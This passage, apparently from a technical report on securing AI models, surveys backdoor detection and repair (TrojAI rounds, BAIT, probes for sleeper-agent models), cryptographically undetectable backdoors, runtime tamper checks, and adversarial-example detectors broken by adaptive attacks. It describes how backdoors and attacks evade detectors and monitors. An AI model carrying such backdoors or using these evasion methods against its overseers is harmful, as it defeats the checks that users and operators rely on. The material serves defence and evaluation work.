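The models in the August 2022 object-detection round had two architectures and one source of images, so a classifier trained on their weights could learn what a normal model of that kind looked like. The models in the February 2023 round had several architectures and image sources, and the differences between them hid the traces of the backdoors. Trigger inversion tests a model's behaviour, so the extra variety affected it less.

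The search relies on the trigger being small and consistent, so it can miss a colour filter over the whole picture or a trigger that looks like part of an ordinary scene, and it can work poorly when several triggers lead to the same class. Researchers in the programme showed that an attacker can also design a backdoor to evade this kind of search without making it less effective.

### Language models

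Text is harder to search than pictures because a word can't be changed gradually the way a pixel can. PICCOLO, another method from the programme, gets around this by replacing the unknown trigger word with a weighted mixture of every word in the vocabulary and adjusting the weights. It scored around 0.9 on 3,839 models, most of them built for narrow tasks such as judging whether a review is positive.

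A general-purpose chatbot has no short list of classes to try as targets, so BAIT looks for the planted output instead of the trigger. It adds each possible first token to a set of ordinary prompts and checks whether the model continues with the same words each time. This works because training a model to repeat a fixed sentence makes each word strongly predict the next. BAIT averaged 0.98 in its developers' tests and scored a perfect 1.00 in the April 2024 round.

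That round had only 12 hidden models, and their backdoors produced fixed sentences. BAIT searches for such sentences, so it has nothing to find when a backdoor makes a model write insecure code in different words each time. Despite the perfect score, Reese and colleagues call large language models an unsolved security problem, because triggers can be abstract ideas or the context of a conversation, and there are too many possible inputs to search.

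Weaker backdoors can also be harder to detect, and an attacker may accept a trigger that works only some of the time if many people use the model. The testers therefore tried detectors on models they had left out of the official rounds. In a question-answering round from August 2023, the median detector's ROC-AUC fell by less than 0.05 on backdoors well below the official standard. In the April 2024 round, four detectors that had been perfect on strong backdoors varied widely on weaker ones, and the worst fell to about chance. The April test used 12 models, too few to show how large the drop usually is, but it shows that a perfect score on strong backdoors may not carry over to weaker ones.

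Microsoft has since built a scanner that relies on language models' tendency to memorise their training data. According to *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026), the scanner tries to make the model reproduce poisoned training examples and looks for pieces of text that recur in them. It then ranks these pieces by how they affect the model's output and its attention, the mechanism that determines how much each token influences the others.

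The scanner found 36 of 41 models with a fixed planted output and flagged none of 13 clean ones. It reconstructed a working trigger for most, but not all, of six models that had learned to write insecure code. The lack of false alarms is encouraging, but a scanner that wrongly flagged 20% of clean models would still pass all 13 about one time in 18. This scanner may also miss triggers that vary or depend on context, especially if the attacker has trained the model not to react to inputs that almost match the trigger.

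*Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) reports partial success with two publicly available backdoored models. Its method found groups of phrases related to each trigger, but none of them activated the backdoor. An investigator using it would have a good idea of where to look but could not show that anything was wrong.

The Microsoft tests covered models from 270 million to 14 billion parameters, and the TrojAI tests covered models up to 9 billion. Reese and colleagues list larger frontier models, reasoning models and agents among the areas their programme did not cover. Detection rates from these tests are therefore weak evidence about the largest models now in use.

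### Probes that read internal activity

A linear probe is a simple classifier that reads a model's internal activity at one layer. The TrojAI testers built theirs from two sets of prompts, one that activated a known backdoor and one that did not. They recorded the layer's activity h for each prompt, as a list of numbers, and averaged it over each set to get μ₁ and μ₀. The score of a new prompt x is

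h(x) · (μ₁ − μ₀)

A high score means that the activity resembles that of prompts which activate the backdoor.

The testers built a probe for every backdoor in 40 language models. At the best layer for each backdoor, the probes averaged 0.935 ROC-AUC, with a median of 0.993. The testers suspected that the probes might just be responding to the trigger's last word, but the scores hardly changed when they also tried clean prompts containing that word. In most cases the signal was clear by the fourth of 32 layers.

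The probes' scores depended most on how the attacker had trained the backdoor. They averaged 0.998 when the planted response came directly after the trigger in the poisoned examples, and 0.865 when it could appear anywhere after the trigger. The overall average therefore depends partly on how many models of each kind the testers included, and an attacker can choose the kind that is harder to detect.

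These scores are also per prompt, unlike the per-model scores on the leaderboard. They measure whether a probe can detect when a known backdoor is active, which is useful for monitoring live inputs but does not show whether anyone could discover the backdoor. The testers knew each trigger and used it to build the probe, whereas a buyer who had examples of the trigger would already know that the model was compromised.

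A probe built from general examples of misbehaviour would avoid this problem. According to *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems*, such probes scored above 0.99 on experimental "sleeper agent" models, even though they were built without examples of the trigger. But a general probe can measure the wrong thing. *Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models* (2026) studied an 8-billion-parameter model with a harmless backdoor that switches it from English to French. Probes that normally identify the language labelled the model's internal activity as English well into the later layers, even though the trigger was present and the model was about to write French.

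Another approach breaks the model's internal activity into many features and looks for ones tied to the backdoor. TrojAI's testers tried this on a small question-answering model but could not isolate such a feature. *LLM Forensics* (2026) had more success with language-switching backdoors in models of 1 billion and 8 billion parameters. Some features separated triggered prompts from other prompts almost perfectly. But the features that detected the trigger did not always control the response, so switching off the most obvious one might leave the backdoor working.

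### Clean models that look backdoored

Some clean models behave as if they had a backdoor. A model trained on images where most cows are on grass may use grass as evidence for "cow", and someone who knows this can exploit it like a planted trigger. Reese and colleagues call such accidental weaknesses natural trojans. They make detection harder because trigger inversion may find one and flag a clean model as backdoored.

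The testers found that in most rounds, between 4% and 14% of the clean models were misjudged by at least half the teams. Many of these models had gone through stronger adversarial training, which hardens a model by training it on adversarial examples. This link did not appear in every round and does not establish a cause, but it raises the possibility that protecting a model against evasion makes it harder to recognise as clean. In one text round, half the misjudged models had been trained on the same dataset, one of 11 in use.

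Natural weaknesses can be very specific. The testers trained a clean model to name about 60 kinds of facility in satellite pictures. Its error rate for military facilities was markedly different in pictures taken between 8 and 9 in the morning. Such a weakness could help someone hide a base without tampering with the model.

The testers computed patches against traffic-sign recognisers to see whether natural trojans could pass for planted ones, and made some of the patches about as small as the planted triggers. Apart from patches that reproduced a planted trigger, none of the small ones on the signs worked more than 80% of the time, while planted triggers worked almost always. A detector can use that gap to rule out some false alarms, but the gap shrinks if the attacker accepts a backdoor that works less often.

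### Detectors that fit the contest too well

A detector can also overfit, by learning details of the models its builders had rather than general signs of a backdoor. The testers ran detectors from each of three image rounds on models from the other two. One team's detectors did well on the December 2020 models they were built for but poorly on those from August 2020 and February 2021. In the February 2021 round, several early entries from another team scored very well on the training models but poorly on the hidden ones. A later entry did worse on the training models and better on the hidden ones, which suggests the team had reduced the overfitting.

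Some teams' detectors generalised better with each round, and the testers found no sign that anyone had tuned a detector to the hidden test models. But moving a method from images to text took substantial work, and many detectors remained sensitive to details that a buyer rarely knows about a supplier's model, such as how long it had trained. Combining detectors from different teams worked better than combining several from one team, though less consistently on the models NIST had held back.

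### Why repair comes without a guarantee

An organisation that suspects a backdoor in an expensive model may not want to discard it. One option is to retrain it. SEAM, a method from the programme, trains the model on clean examples with random labels until it loses both the backdoor and its ability to do its normal task, then retrains it on the task with a small set of correctly labelled examples. Other methods remove suspicious units, clean the inputs or correct the model's internal activity as it runs.

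TrojAI scored repairs by a measure called fidelity:

fidelity = (fall in attack success rate ÷ original attack success rate) × (accuracy after ÷ accuracy before)

If a repair cuts a backdoor's success rate on triggered inputs from 100% to 20% and lowers the model's accuracy from 90% to 81%, the repair's fidelity is 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.72. For a model that never had a backdoor, the first factor is set to 1, so the score reflects only the accuracy lost to an unnecessary repair.

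In a June 2024 round on image classifiers, removing weights scored 0.52, while a method that corrected internal activity scored at least 0.94. The second method was trained on 288 earlier models, half of which had similar backdoors, and used 300 clean images for reference, material that few organisations would have.

Language models were harder to repair. The best entry in the October 2024 round scored 0.52, and the models it repaired still responded to their triggers 66% of the time on average. Another entry reduced this to about 40%, but it also lowered the models' score on a general-knowledge exam to 25%, the score expected from guessing on four-option questions.

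The organisers could measure the remaining 66% because they had planted the triggers. A defender who does not know the trigger cannot tell whether a repair has worked. Reconstructing a trigger first helps, but it may not match the one that was planted. *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* (2026) found that words other than the planted trigger could also activate backdoors in language models. Any of these words will reveal the backdoor, which makes it easier to discover, but a defender who blocks one word may leave others that still work.

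Standard safety training failed to remove the sleeper-agent backdoors, but there has been some progress since. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* notes that a form of adversarial training that disturbs a model's internal activity instead of its input improved removal without knowledge of the trigger. Even so, a buyer has no guarantee that this would work on a new model with an unknown backdoor.

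### Backdoors that nobody can detect

Better detectors may not fully solve the problem. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) proved that a malicious trainer can plant some backdoors that no efficient test can find, if standard cryptographic assumptions hold.

Their first result shows how to hide a backdoor in any model from a defender who can only submit inputs and see the answers. It uses a digital signature, a code that only the holder of a secret key can produce but that anyone can check. The attacker adds a hidden check to the model, which gives the attacker's answer if an input carries a valid signature and otherwise behaves normally. A tester without the key has practically no chance of producing a valid signature, so the backdoored model answers every test exactly as the clean one would. The result does not guarantee that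 the backdoor stays hidden from a defender who can inspect the model's inner workings and might notice the check.

The second result covers a defender with full access, including to the weights and training data, but it applies only to certain learning methods. These methods compute randomly chosen combinations of the input, called random features, and then learn how much weight to give each one. The attacker can follow the prescribed algorithm and use the prescribed data, but secretly chooses the supposedly random numbers in a way that looks random to anyone else.

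The proof rules out a universal detector. Testing a model only through its answers can never prove that it has no backdoor, however many inputs the tester tries. The proof does not show that every backdoor is undetectable, and the second result does not extend to language models or deep networks in general. The proof is also compatible with TrojAI's high scores, because the programme mostly tested backdoors that did not use cryptography.

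An attacker who can only poison the training data has fewer options. *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (Kaneko, 2026) considers backdoors in which the rule that recognises a trigger reaches the model only through the labels of poisoned examples. The attacker can plant such a rule only if the training procedure can learn it from those examples. A defender with equally many labelled examples can run the same procedure and learn the rule, so the attacker cannot plant a rule that is too hard for that defender to learn.

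Experiments on four language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters fitted this argument. The attacker's success and the defender's reconstruction rose together when the secret rule was easy to learn, and both stayed at chance when it was hard. The defender needs examples of inputs that activate the backdoor, perhaps from a red team or an investigation after an attack, and Kaneko's proof covers reconstructing the rule but not detecting that a model has a backdoor. The proof also doesn't contradict Goldwasser and colleagues' result, because their attacker controls the training. A dishonest supplier who trains the model might therefore be able to use cryptography to hide a backdoor in this way, though a stranger who only slips mislabelled examples into a dataset cannot.

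## How can operators notice tampering while a system runs?

Inspecting a finished model may miss a backdoor, and it cannot reveal changes that an attacker makes later. Operators can also check a system while it runs by confirming that the software and weights are the approved ones, testing whether the model still answers as it should, looking for signs of manipulation in its inputs, and tracking its results over time. Each check covers a different part of the system, so none can replace the others. Of these checks, input checks have performed worst against attackers who prepare for them.

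### Are the software and weights the approved ones?

A checksum, or hash, is a short code computed from a file. With a secure method such as SHA-256, changing even a single bit of the file produces a different code. An operator records the code of the approved model file and recomputes it later. A mismatch shows that the file has changed, but not how or why.

A digital signature on the hash also shows who approved the file. *Signing ML Artifacts* (2025), guidance from the Coalition for Secure AI (CoSAI), an industry group, recommends signing the model as early as possible, because an insider could alter it between training and publication. It also recommends verifying the signature immediately before the software loads the model.

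A valid signature does not prove that a model behaves correctly, because someone may have poisoned the model before it was signed. If an attacker adds mislabelled examples of trucks to the training data for the drone's recogniser, the supplier may unknowingly sign the backdoored model, and every later signature check will pass. CoSAI acknowledges that signing does not guarantee performance or robustness. Publishers can also sign claims about a model, such as its test score or the data used to train it, but those claims can be false even when the signature is valid.

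Signatures also protect only what they cover. *Conjunctive Poisoning in AI Supply-Chain Applications* (2026) points out that publishers often sign the weights but not the templates and settings that shape each request. An attacker can change these, and the signature on the weights will still verify. Signing the whole package and verifying it at the time of use exposes such changes.

Many people run a compressed copy of a model instead of the file the developer signed. Compression, often done by a third party, stores the weights with fewer bits so that a large model fits on an ordinary computer. In *What You Sign Is Not What You Run*, Liu and Tsai (2026) examined 198 of the most downloaded collections of compressed models on Hugging Face. None recorded enough detail for an outsider to repeat the compression and confirm that the result matched bit for bit. When Liu and Tsai supplied two missing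 details for four of the collections, they reproduced seven of eight files exactly on one common type of processor, so better records would solve much of the problem. But an exact match shows only that nobody tampered with the model during compression, and a model that was already malicious would still pass.

Checking the file on disk does not reveal faults in the copy in memory, such as bit flips caused by Rowhammer. *BridgeHammer* (2026) tested a defence that recomputes the hash of the weights in memory before each inference. The check took 2.42 milliseconds for a model with 262 kibibytes of weights and 206 milliseconds for one with 24.3 mebibytes. A drone camera running at 30 frames a second captures about six frames in 206 milliseconds, so the drone could not run this check on the larger model before processing every frame.

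*SANAI* (2026) describes a faster alternative for chips that run small models. It stores check bits in the least important bits of the weights, and a circuit compares them with the remaining bits as the chip reads the weights. If they don't match, the circuit raises an alarm and software uses the check bits to repair the damage. The design is meant for small numbers of flipped bits, not replacement of the whole model.

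### Attestation by the hardware

When a model runs on someone else's computer, the customer has little reason to trust a hash that the same computer reports. Remote attestation relies on the processor for this evidence instead. A trusted execution environment is a protected area of a processor and its memory that even the machine's operating system cannot read or alter. When software starts there, the hardware measures what was loaded and signs the measurement with a key that the customer can trace to the manufacturer, as *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (2026) explains. The customer then compares the measurement with the approved one.

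*Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (2026) notes that attestation evidence is only as good as the protected area, the list of approved software and the manufacturer's security. Like a signature, attestation can miss a backdoor in the approved model because the measurement can still match.

Speed is no longer a serious obstacle. The survey *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) reports that the protection slowed an 8-billion-parameter language model by less than 7% and a 70-billion-parameter model hardly at all. Several smaller companies sell this kind of service. However, *Beyond Training* (2026) found that Google and Amazon offered the underlying technology, but not through their main model services, and that Anthropic and OpenAI documented no such option.

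Physical access is a more serious problem. In October 2025, researchers announced TEE.fail, an attack that defeats the latest protected areas from Intel, AMD and Nvidia. It needs cheap hardware, control of the operating system and a few minutes with the machine. According to SecurityWeek, the researchers also used it to break attestation for graphics processors, which run most large models. Intel's security notice *TEE.fail* (2025) says that its products are still not meant to resist physical attacks of this type. Schneier (2025), in *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves*, objects that physical access is the very threat these products are supposed to address. The exclusion may be acceptable for a guarded data centre, but it matters a great deal for a drone that an enemy could capture and put back into use.

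### Does the served model still answer as it should?

Most customers who use a model over the internet have no attestation and never see the weights, so they can only send requests and study the answers. Researchers developed most audits of this kind to catch providers that charge for one model and serve a cheaper one, but the same audits can expose a model that an intruder has altered.

The most sensitive method uses more than the text of the answer. Before a language model picks a token, it gives every possible token a probability, and some services report the logarithms of the highest ones. Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025), in *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, repeatedly sent a single letter and requested one token in reply. For each of the n tokens that appeared, they averaged the reported value over an earlier batch of replies (aᵢ) and a later one (bᵢ), and computed

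S = (1/n) × Σ |aᵢ − bᵢ|

The values fluctuate even when the model stays the same, so only an unusually large S suggests a change. In tests on altered versions of five small models, the method detected changes as slight as one step of ordinary fine-tuning. Its ROC-AUC was 0.915, compared with 0.878 for a test of 100 algebra questions. Hourly checks would cost about $0.14 a year with this method and $332 with the algebra test.

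Chauvin and colleagues monitored 189 public model services for more than four months and found 37 suspected unannounced changes. None of the providers they contacted confirmed a specific change. The method cannot distinguish a new model from new hardware or software, and only 23% of the services they could reach on a large gateway reported the probabilities it needs.

Audits that rely on text alone are weaker. In *Are You Getting What You Pay For?*, Cai, Shi and colleagues (2025) trained classifiers to tell the answers of four models from those of their compressed versions, but accuracy stayed at about 50%, no better than guessing. Asking a model to identify itself did not help, because a compressed model gives the same name as the original.

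*API-TAIL* (2026) covers a harder case, where a provider sends only some requests to a substitute model. The auditor needs a copy of the claimed model to measure how surprising each answer would be if that model had written it. An honest provider's settings tend to raise or lower the surprise of all answers together, while a substitute produces individual answers that stand out. The method adjusts for the shared shift and counts the outliers.

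With 200 requests, the audit wrongly flagged each of 26 honest services at most 6.9% of the time. When a substitute answered 10% of requests, the audit detected it at least 69% of the time in 13 of 16 test settings, while two older methods, recalibrated to tolerate the same range of honest settings, never did. In one setting, however, the audit never detected the substitute, which was the previous version of the same model, served by its own developer. Even when that version answered a quarter of the requests, the audit caught it only 7% of the time.

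In *Real Money, Fake Models*, Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) tested 24 models offered by three unofficial resellers, and 11 failed a check meant to identify which model was answering. On a set of medical questions, Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 83.8% through Google's own service and about 37% through the resellers. Zhang and colleagues warn that a service that passes once may use a different model later.

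A dishonest provider can also recognise unusual audit requests and send them to the genuine model, as *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (2025) points out. Audits, like ordinary tests, are unlikely to include a backdoor's trigger. Planting a backdoor in a running service might change its ordinary answers enough for a sensitive test to detect. But if the backdoor was there when monitoring began, the baseline already includes it.

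### Does an input look manipulated?

An unaltered model can pass every check described so far and still misclassify a truck with an adversarial patch on it. Operators can add a detector that examines each input and rejects suspicious ones, much as language model filters do for injected text. These detectors often work well until an attacker designs inputs to evade them.

In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected*, the best-known demonstration that such detectors can be evaded, Carlini and Wagner (2017) tested ten detectors from seven then-recent papers and defeated all of them. When the attacks targeted the detectors as well as the models, five detectors added no robustness, three added a little, and two helped only on simple pictures. One detector caught 98.5% of altered handwritten digits when the attacker ignored it, but an attack adapted to it succeeded every time with changes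 only about 10% larger. On small colour photographs, detectors of the same kind had to flag 40% of clean pictures to catch 70% of altered ones, even when the attacker did not know about them.

Tramèr (2021), in *Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them*, gave a mathematical reason to expect such failures. Suppose a model with a detector withstands every change up to size ε, either by rejecting the altered picture or by labelling it correctly. It is then possible to build a classifier that labels pictures correctly under every change up to ε/2, with no option to reject:

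1. Take a picture that an attacker has altered by at most ε/2. If the detector accepts it, use the label the model gives.
2. If the detector rejects it, search all pictures within ε/2 of it for one that the detector accepts, and use that picture's label.

The search can always find an accepted picture, because the original is within ε/2 of the input and the detector accepts it. Any picture the search finds is also within ε/2 of the input, so it is at most ε/2 + ε/2 = ε from the original. The model correctly labels every accepted picture within that distance, so the label is right.

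The search would take far too long to run in practice, so the proof does not provide a usable classifier. It can still show that a claim about a detector is implausible, though it does not show that good detectors are impossible. For example, a detector with 90% robust accuracy against changes of 8 brightness steps out of 255 implies a classifier with 90% robust accuracy against changes of 4 steps, when the best known classifier managed about 79%. Tramèr applied this test to 14 published detectors and found that 12 implied classifiers far better than any that existed, though none of the papers presenting those 12 mentioned such an advance.

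Newer detectors have improved, but adaptive attacks still get past many of them. *Revisiting Adversarial Patch Defenses on Object Detectors* (Zheng, Sun and colleagues, 2025) compared 11 defences against adversarial patches using 94,000 images. Adaptive attacks bypassed many of the defences, although those with complex or partly random models held up relatively well. Some earlier results also depended on careful tuning. *Enhancing Adversarial Example Detection Through Model Explanation* (2025) retested the AmI detector and found that it could not detect a standard attack at its default setting. The paper traced AmI's high published accuracy to one tuned number.

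*Learning to Verify* (Vashagh and Razavi-Far, 2026) describes a second model, trained to resist adaptive attacks, that checks how strongly it agrees with the first model's label. On CIFAR-10, 57% of the attacked images that fooled the first model also got past the second, even though the attacks were of the type used in training. The second model also wrongly flagged 5.6% of clean images. Older detectors did substantially worse when attacked in the same way. An attack that measured the size of a change differently got past the new detector 96% of the time.

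Some detectors look at the history of requests instead of a single input, because a black-box attacker who learns from a model's answers usually has to send many similar pictures. *Enhancing Stateful Detection of Adversarial Attacks with Soft-labels' Temporality* (2026) reports that an adaptive attack beat its version of this method only by adding a lot of visible noise. The method offers no protection if the attacker prepares the picture on another model and sends it once. It also does little to protect a drone, because the drone's enemies put objects in front of the camera and never see the model's answers.

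A system with several sensors can compare their readings. If the drone's satellite-navigation receiver shows a 300-metre jump while its motion sensors show steady flight, at least one of them is wrong. Comparing camera and lidar data can likewise expose a printed pattern that has no matching shape. This method fails when one attack misleads both sensors, as the 3D-printed objects described earlier did. Sensors also disagree slightly in normal use, so the system has to tolerate small differences that an attacker might exploit.

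### Have the results drifted?

Running test cases with known answers is the simplest way to monitor results. The drone's crew could store 200 labelled pictures and run them through the recogniser before each flight. An unchanged vision model should give nearly identical answers every time, so even one new mistake deserves investigation. This test would catch a damaged weight file or a faulty update if it changed the model's answer for any of those pictures. It would miss a backdoor whose trigger is not in the set, and it cannot detect a patch on a real truck. The results are harder to interpret after developers retrain the model, because some answers should then change.

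A language model's answers vary even when nothing is wrong, so a test needs more questions and costs more. Chauvin and colleagues mention one attempt to test five models four times a day, which was stopped after 40 days because it cost $5 a day.

Operators can also keep outcome logs, which compare what the system reported with what turned out to be true. If patrols keep finding trucks where the drone reported buses, the log will show the errors, whatever their cause. This is the only one of the four checks that measures the failure the operator cares about. However, it reveals errors late, and only if someone learns the true outcome, which a drone crew may never do.

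People sometimes notice problems that nobody thought to measure. In three incidents in 2025, users of the social network X received a version of the Grok chatbot with modified instructions. According to Chauvin and colleagues, two were blamed on rogue employees and one on a bad update. A hash of the weights would have matched in all three cases if only the instructions had changed. User reports help less when an attack hides its effects, for example by making an email assistant leave a deadline out of its summary.

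### Why most alarms are false

In the earlier example, about one in 63 of the drone's alarms was real. A much more accurate detector can produce an even higher proportion of false alarms if tampering is rarer. Suppose a detector examines 100,000 inputs, and an attacker has tampered with 10 of them. It catches 95% of tampered inputs and wrongly flags 1% of clean ones.

- True alarms: 10 × 0.95 = 9.5
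- False alarms: 99,990 × 0.01 ≈ 1,000

The operator gets about 1,000 false alarms for 9 or 10 true ones, so fewer than one alarm in 100 is real. In general,

share of alarms that are real = p × d / (p × d + (1 − p) × f)

where p is the share of inputs that are tampered with, d is the detection rate and f is the false-positive rate. A perfect detection rate would add only half a true alarm on average and leave all the false ones. For half the alarms to be real, the false-positive rate would have to fall from 1% to about 0.01%.

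A camera running at 30 frames a second takes 100,000 pictures in less than an hour. A detector with a 1% false-positive rate would therefore raise a false alarm every three or four seconds on average. Current detectors would do worse against an adaptive attacker. At the same false-positive rate, the one that Vashagh and Razavi-Far built caught 21.5% of attacks on CIFAR-10, or about two in ten.

*A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (2026) found that most evaluations of AI agent defences leave out the false-positive rate. A defence that stops 95% of attacks but blocks 40% of legitimate actions would look excellent in such an evaluation, even though it would be unusable.

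### When a second check helps

Combining two checks can remove most false alarms if the checks make different mistakes. The table uses the same 100,000 inputs and two checks, each with a 95% detection rate and a 1% false-positive rate.

| When the alarm sounds | True alarms | False alarms |
|---|---|---|
| One check flags the input | 9.5 | 1,000 |
| Either of two independent checks flags it | almost 10 | 1,990 |
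| Both of two independent checks flag it | 9 | 10 |
| Both flag it, but the second repeats 30% of the first one's false alarms | 9 | 300 |

Nearly half the alarms in the third row are real, but only about 3% are in the last row, because the checks share some of their errors. Two detectors that read the same camera image may both react to fog or glare, so their agreement is weaker evidence of tampering than it seems.

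The table also assumes that the attacker doesn't try to evade the second check. If the alarm needs both checks to agree, an attacker has to evade only one of them. Letting either check trigger the alarm forces the attacker to evade both, but it doubles the false alarms. A reasonable compromise is to let either check trigger a further automatic inspection, such as a comparison with another sensor, and to alert a person only if that also finds something wrong.

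Checks are most independent when an attacker needs a different kind of access to defeat each one. A program that hashes the weights is little help if an intruder controls the computer it runs on, because the intruder can change the program or the recorded hash. *BARE-AI* (2026) instead places a monitor on the chip, in a type of memory that Rowhammer does not affect and ordinary software cannot reach, so an attacker who flips bits in the weights can't switch off the monitor in the same way. The monitor is still not fully independent, because an attacker who learned what it measures might choose changes too small to set it off.

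### What to do after an alarm

The operator first has to work out what failed, and can start by running the suspicious pictures through a trusted copy of the model on another machine. If the copy gives a different answer, something has probably changed in the deployed model, its software or its hardware. If the copy makes the same mistake, the cause is more likely to be the input or a flaw that was already in the approved model.

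A mistake may result from an attack or from distribution shift. Errors that begin with the first snowfall and affect every vehicle suggest distribution shift. Errors on one truck in clear weather, where the lidar and camera readings don't match, are more suspicious. Often the evidence will be inconclusive, and the operator will have to limit the system's use before knowing the cause.

Investigators need the original sensor data, the exact model and software versions, the settings, any documents the model looked up, and a log of what the system did. The operator should save these before repairing anything, because reloading a model erases any bit flips in memory and the evidence that they occurred. According to CoSAI, signed records of how a model was made can also help investigators trace a fault to a particular dataset or training step.

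Meanwhile, the system can fall back to a safe mode. A drone might stop acting on the recogniser's labels, pass its pictures to a person or return to base. False alarms would also trigger safe mode, and with 1,000 an hour the drone would hardly fly. If a cheap printed pattern reliably sets off the alarm, an attacker can use it to take the drone out of service without fooling the recogniser.

Restoring a known version helps if someone changed the model after approval. It does nothing against an adversarial patch, because the patch doesn't alter the model. It can also bring the problem back if the poisoning happened before the operator saved the backup. If developers retrain a recogniser on footage from earlier flights, they may need to go back several versions and lose legitimate improvements.

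### Why a disconnected drone is harder to protect

Most of these steps assume a reliable connection. *Software-Defined Defence* (2026), a white paper from the German research institute fortiss by Sofia, Mendez and colleagues, describes military networks whose links are often jammed, intermittent or slow. A drone without a link can't send pictures to an analyst or to a trusted copy of the model on a larger computer. It also can't fetch the current list of approved versions, so it might accept an old model that its makers have withdrawn.

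The drone therefore has to carry its own checks, a spare model and storage for evidence, within tight limits on weight and power. Self-repairing weights like those in *SANAI* are attractive because they need no outside copy. But a crash or capture can destroy the evidence, and attestation was not built to withstand the physical access an enemy has after capturing the drone.

Stopping a drone in flight is more dangerous than stopping an online service. A website can refuse a request and let the user try again, but a drone has to do something within seconds. Its safe mode needs to work without the suspect component, and without satellite navigation if the attacker has disrupted it.

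Repairs may also take longer. Sofia and colleagues note that military hardware stays in service for decades, while its AI models may need updates within hours. They want systems that monitor themselves and lose functions gradually instead of all at once, but they list basic adversarial testing among the tasks for 2026 and 2027. Civilian industries have already tried many of the methods they recommend, but not against an enemy who jams the link and tries to set off the alarm.

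## How much does hardening achieve in the laboratory?

Hardening is the attempt to make a model give the right answer even when its input has been manipulated, which would leave operators less dependent on alarms and safe modes. Researchers have two main methods for image-recognition models: adversarial training, which trains the model on attacked images, and certified methods, which prove that no change below a stated size can alter an answer. They usually measure robust accuracy, the share of inputs a model still gets right under a stated attack. On the most-studied test, the best robust accuracy has risen from about 46% in 2017 to about 74%, against changes that most people would barely notice.

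### Training a model on its own worst cases

Ordinary training looks for the weights, θ, that make the average loss small on clean pictures. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, put an attacker inside that calculation:

minimise, over θ, the average of [ the maximum of L(f_θ(x + δ), y) over every δ with ‖δ‖ ≤ ε ]

The part in brackets represents the evasion attack, which finds the permitted change δ to each picture x with label y that causes the largest error. The outer part is training, which adjusts the weights until even that change causes little error. In practice, the program repeatedly attacks the current model and then trains it on the attacked pictures with their correct labels.

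If the worst-case loss fell almost to zero, no permitted change could fool the model on those pictures. But nobody can compute the exact worst case for a deep network, so the program approximates it by changing the picture in several small steps. Mądry and colleagues repeated this search from 100,000 random starting points on a handful of pictures and reached nearly the same loss each time. That suggests the search gets close to the worst that attacks of this type can do, although a rare, much worse change could still exist.

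Training against weak attacks gives little protection against stronger ones. Models trained against large changes found in a single step learned to resist that search but had no resistance to a longer one. The size of the network also matters, because a hardened model has to classify a whole region around each picture correctly instead of a single point. Some small networks trained this way returned the same answer for every picture.

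In tests on CIFAR-10, attacks could change each colour value by up to 8 of its 255 brightness steps. The best hardened network scored 87.3% on clean pictures and 45.8% under the strongest attack tried. The same design with ordinary training scored 95.2% on clean pictures. Attacks prepared on a separately trained hardened copy reduced the hardened network's accuracy to 64.2%. Attacks prepared on an ordinary model left it at about 86%, so a black-box attacker with only an ordinary substitute would have achieved very little.

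### Defences that failed against adaptive attacks

Other researchers published defences that seemed to do better. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) examined nine defences that claimed to resist white-box attackers, all accepted that year by a leading machine-learning conference. Seven relied on obfuscated gradients, meaning that the gradients an attacker would follow were missing, random or useless. Standard attacks stalled, so the models looked robust even though inputs that fooled them still existed.

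Athalye and colleagues adapted their attacks to each defence and broke six of the seven completely and the other partly. Four of the seven had been presented as robust on CIFAR-10, but the attacks reduced their accuracy there to between 0% and 9%. Models trained with the adversarial training method of Mądry and colleagues kept 47% accuracy under attack on the same dataset.

In response to the criticism, developers began to include adaptive tests when they published new defences. The share that did so rose from almost none in 2017 to a third in 2018 and nearly all by 2020. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) then attacked thirteen recent defences, almost all of which had been tested in this way, and reduced the accuracy of every one to well below the published figure. Most were no more robust than the undefended model.

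Breaking the thirteen defences took no new attack techniques. Developers had often tested their defence with an attack that had broken an earlier one, without adapting it, and the attacks that worked were consistently simpler than those in the original papers. Tramèr and colleagues chose the thirteen to illustrate different ideas, so the result does not estimate how many defences fail overall. It does show that an adaptive test by a defence's own developers is weak evidence that the defence works, perhaps because developers are not the best people to break a defence they have just built.

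The pattern has continued with diffusion-based purification, in which an image generator cleans each picture before the model sees it. Talluri reports that the method looked strong until researchers calculated its gradients correctly and allowed for its randomness, and then its robustness collapsed. Jiang and colleagues still rate adversarial training as the most effective defence for vision models.

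### Rules for a fairer test

Athalye and colleagues listed warning signs that a test is faulty. Each is a result that should not occur if the attack is working properly:

- A one-step attack beats a longer search.
- A black-box attack beats a white-box one, although the white-box attacker knows strictly more.
- Accuracy stays above zero when the attacker may change the picture without limit.
- Random changes fool the model where a directed search failed.
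- A larger permitted change doesn't help the attacker.

A weak defence can still pass all five checks, so researchers also wanted a common test that developers could not tune in their own favour. Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues run *RobustBench*, a public leaderboard that tests every model with AutoAttack, a fixed set of four attacks. According to Talluri, when AutoAttack's developers used it to re-test more than 50 defended models, robust accuracy was lower than before for all but one, often by more than 10 percentage points.

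The leaderboard generally accepts only models with usable gradients, no randomness and no optimisation loop inside the model. These rules exclude the designs that most often make attacks stall without making the model more robust. For the remaining models, Croce and colleagues argue that a fixed set of attacks gives a mostly accurate estimate of their robustness.

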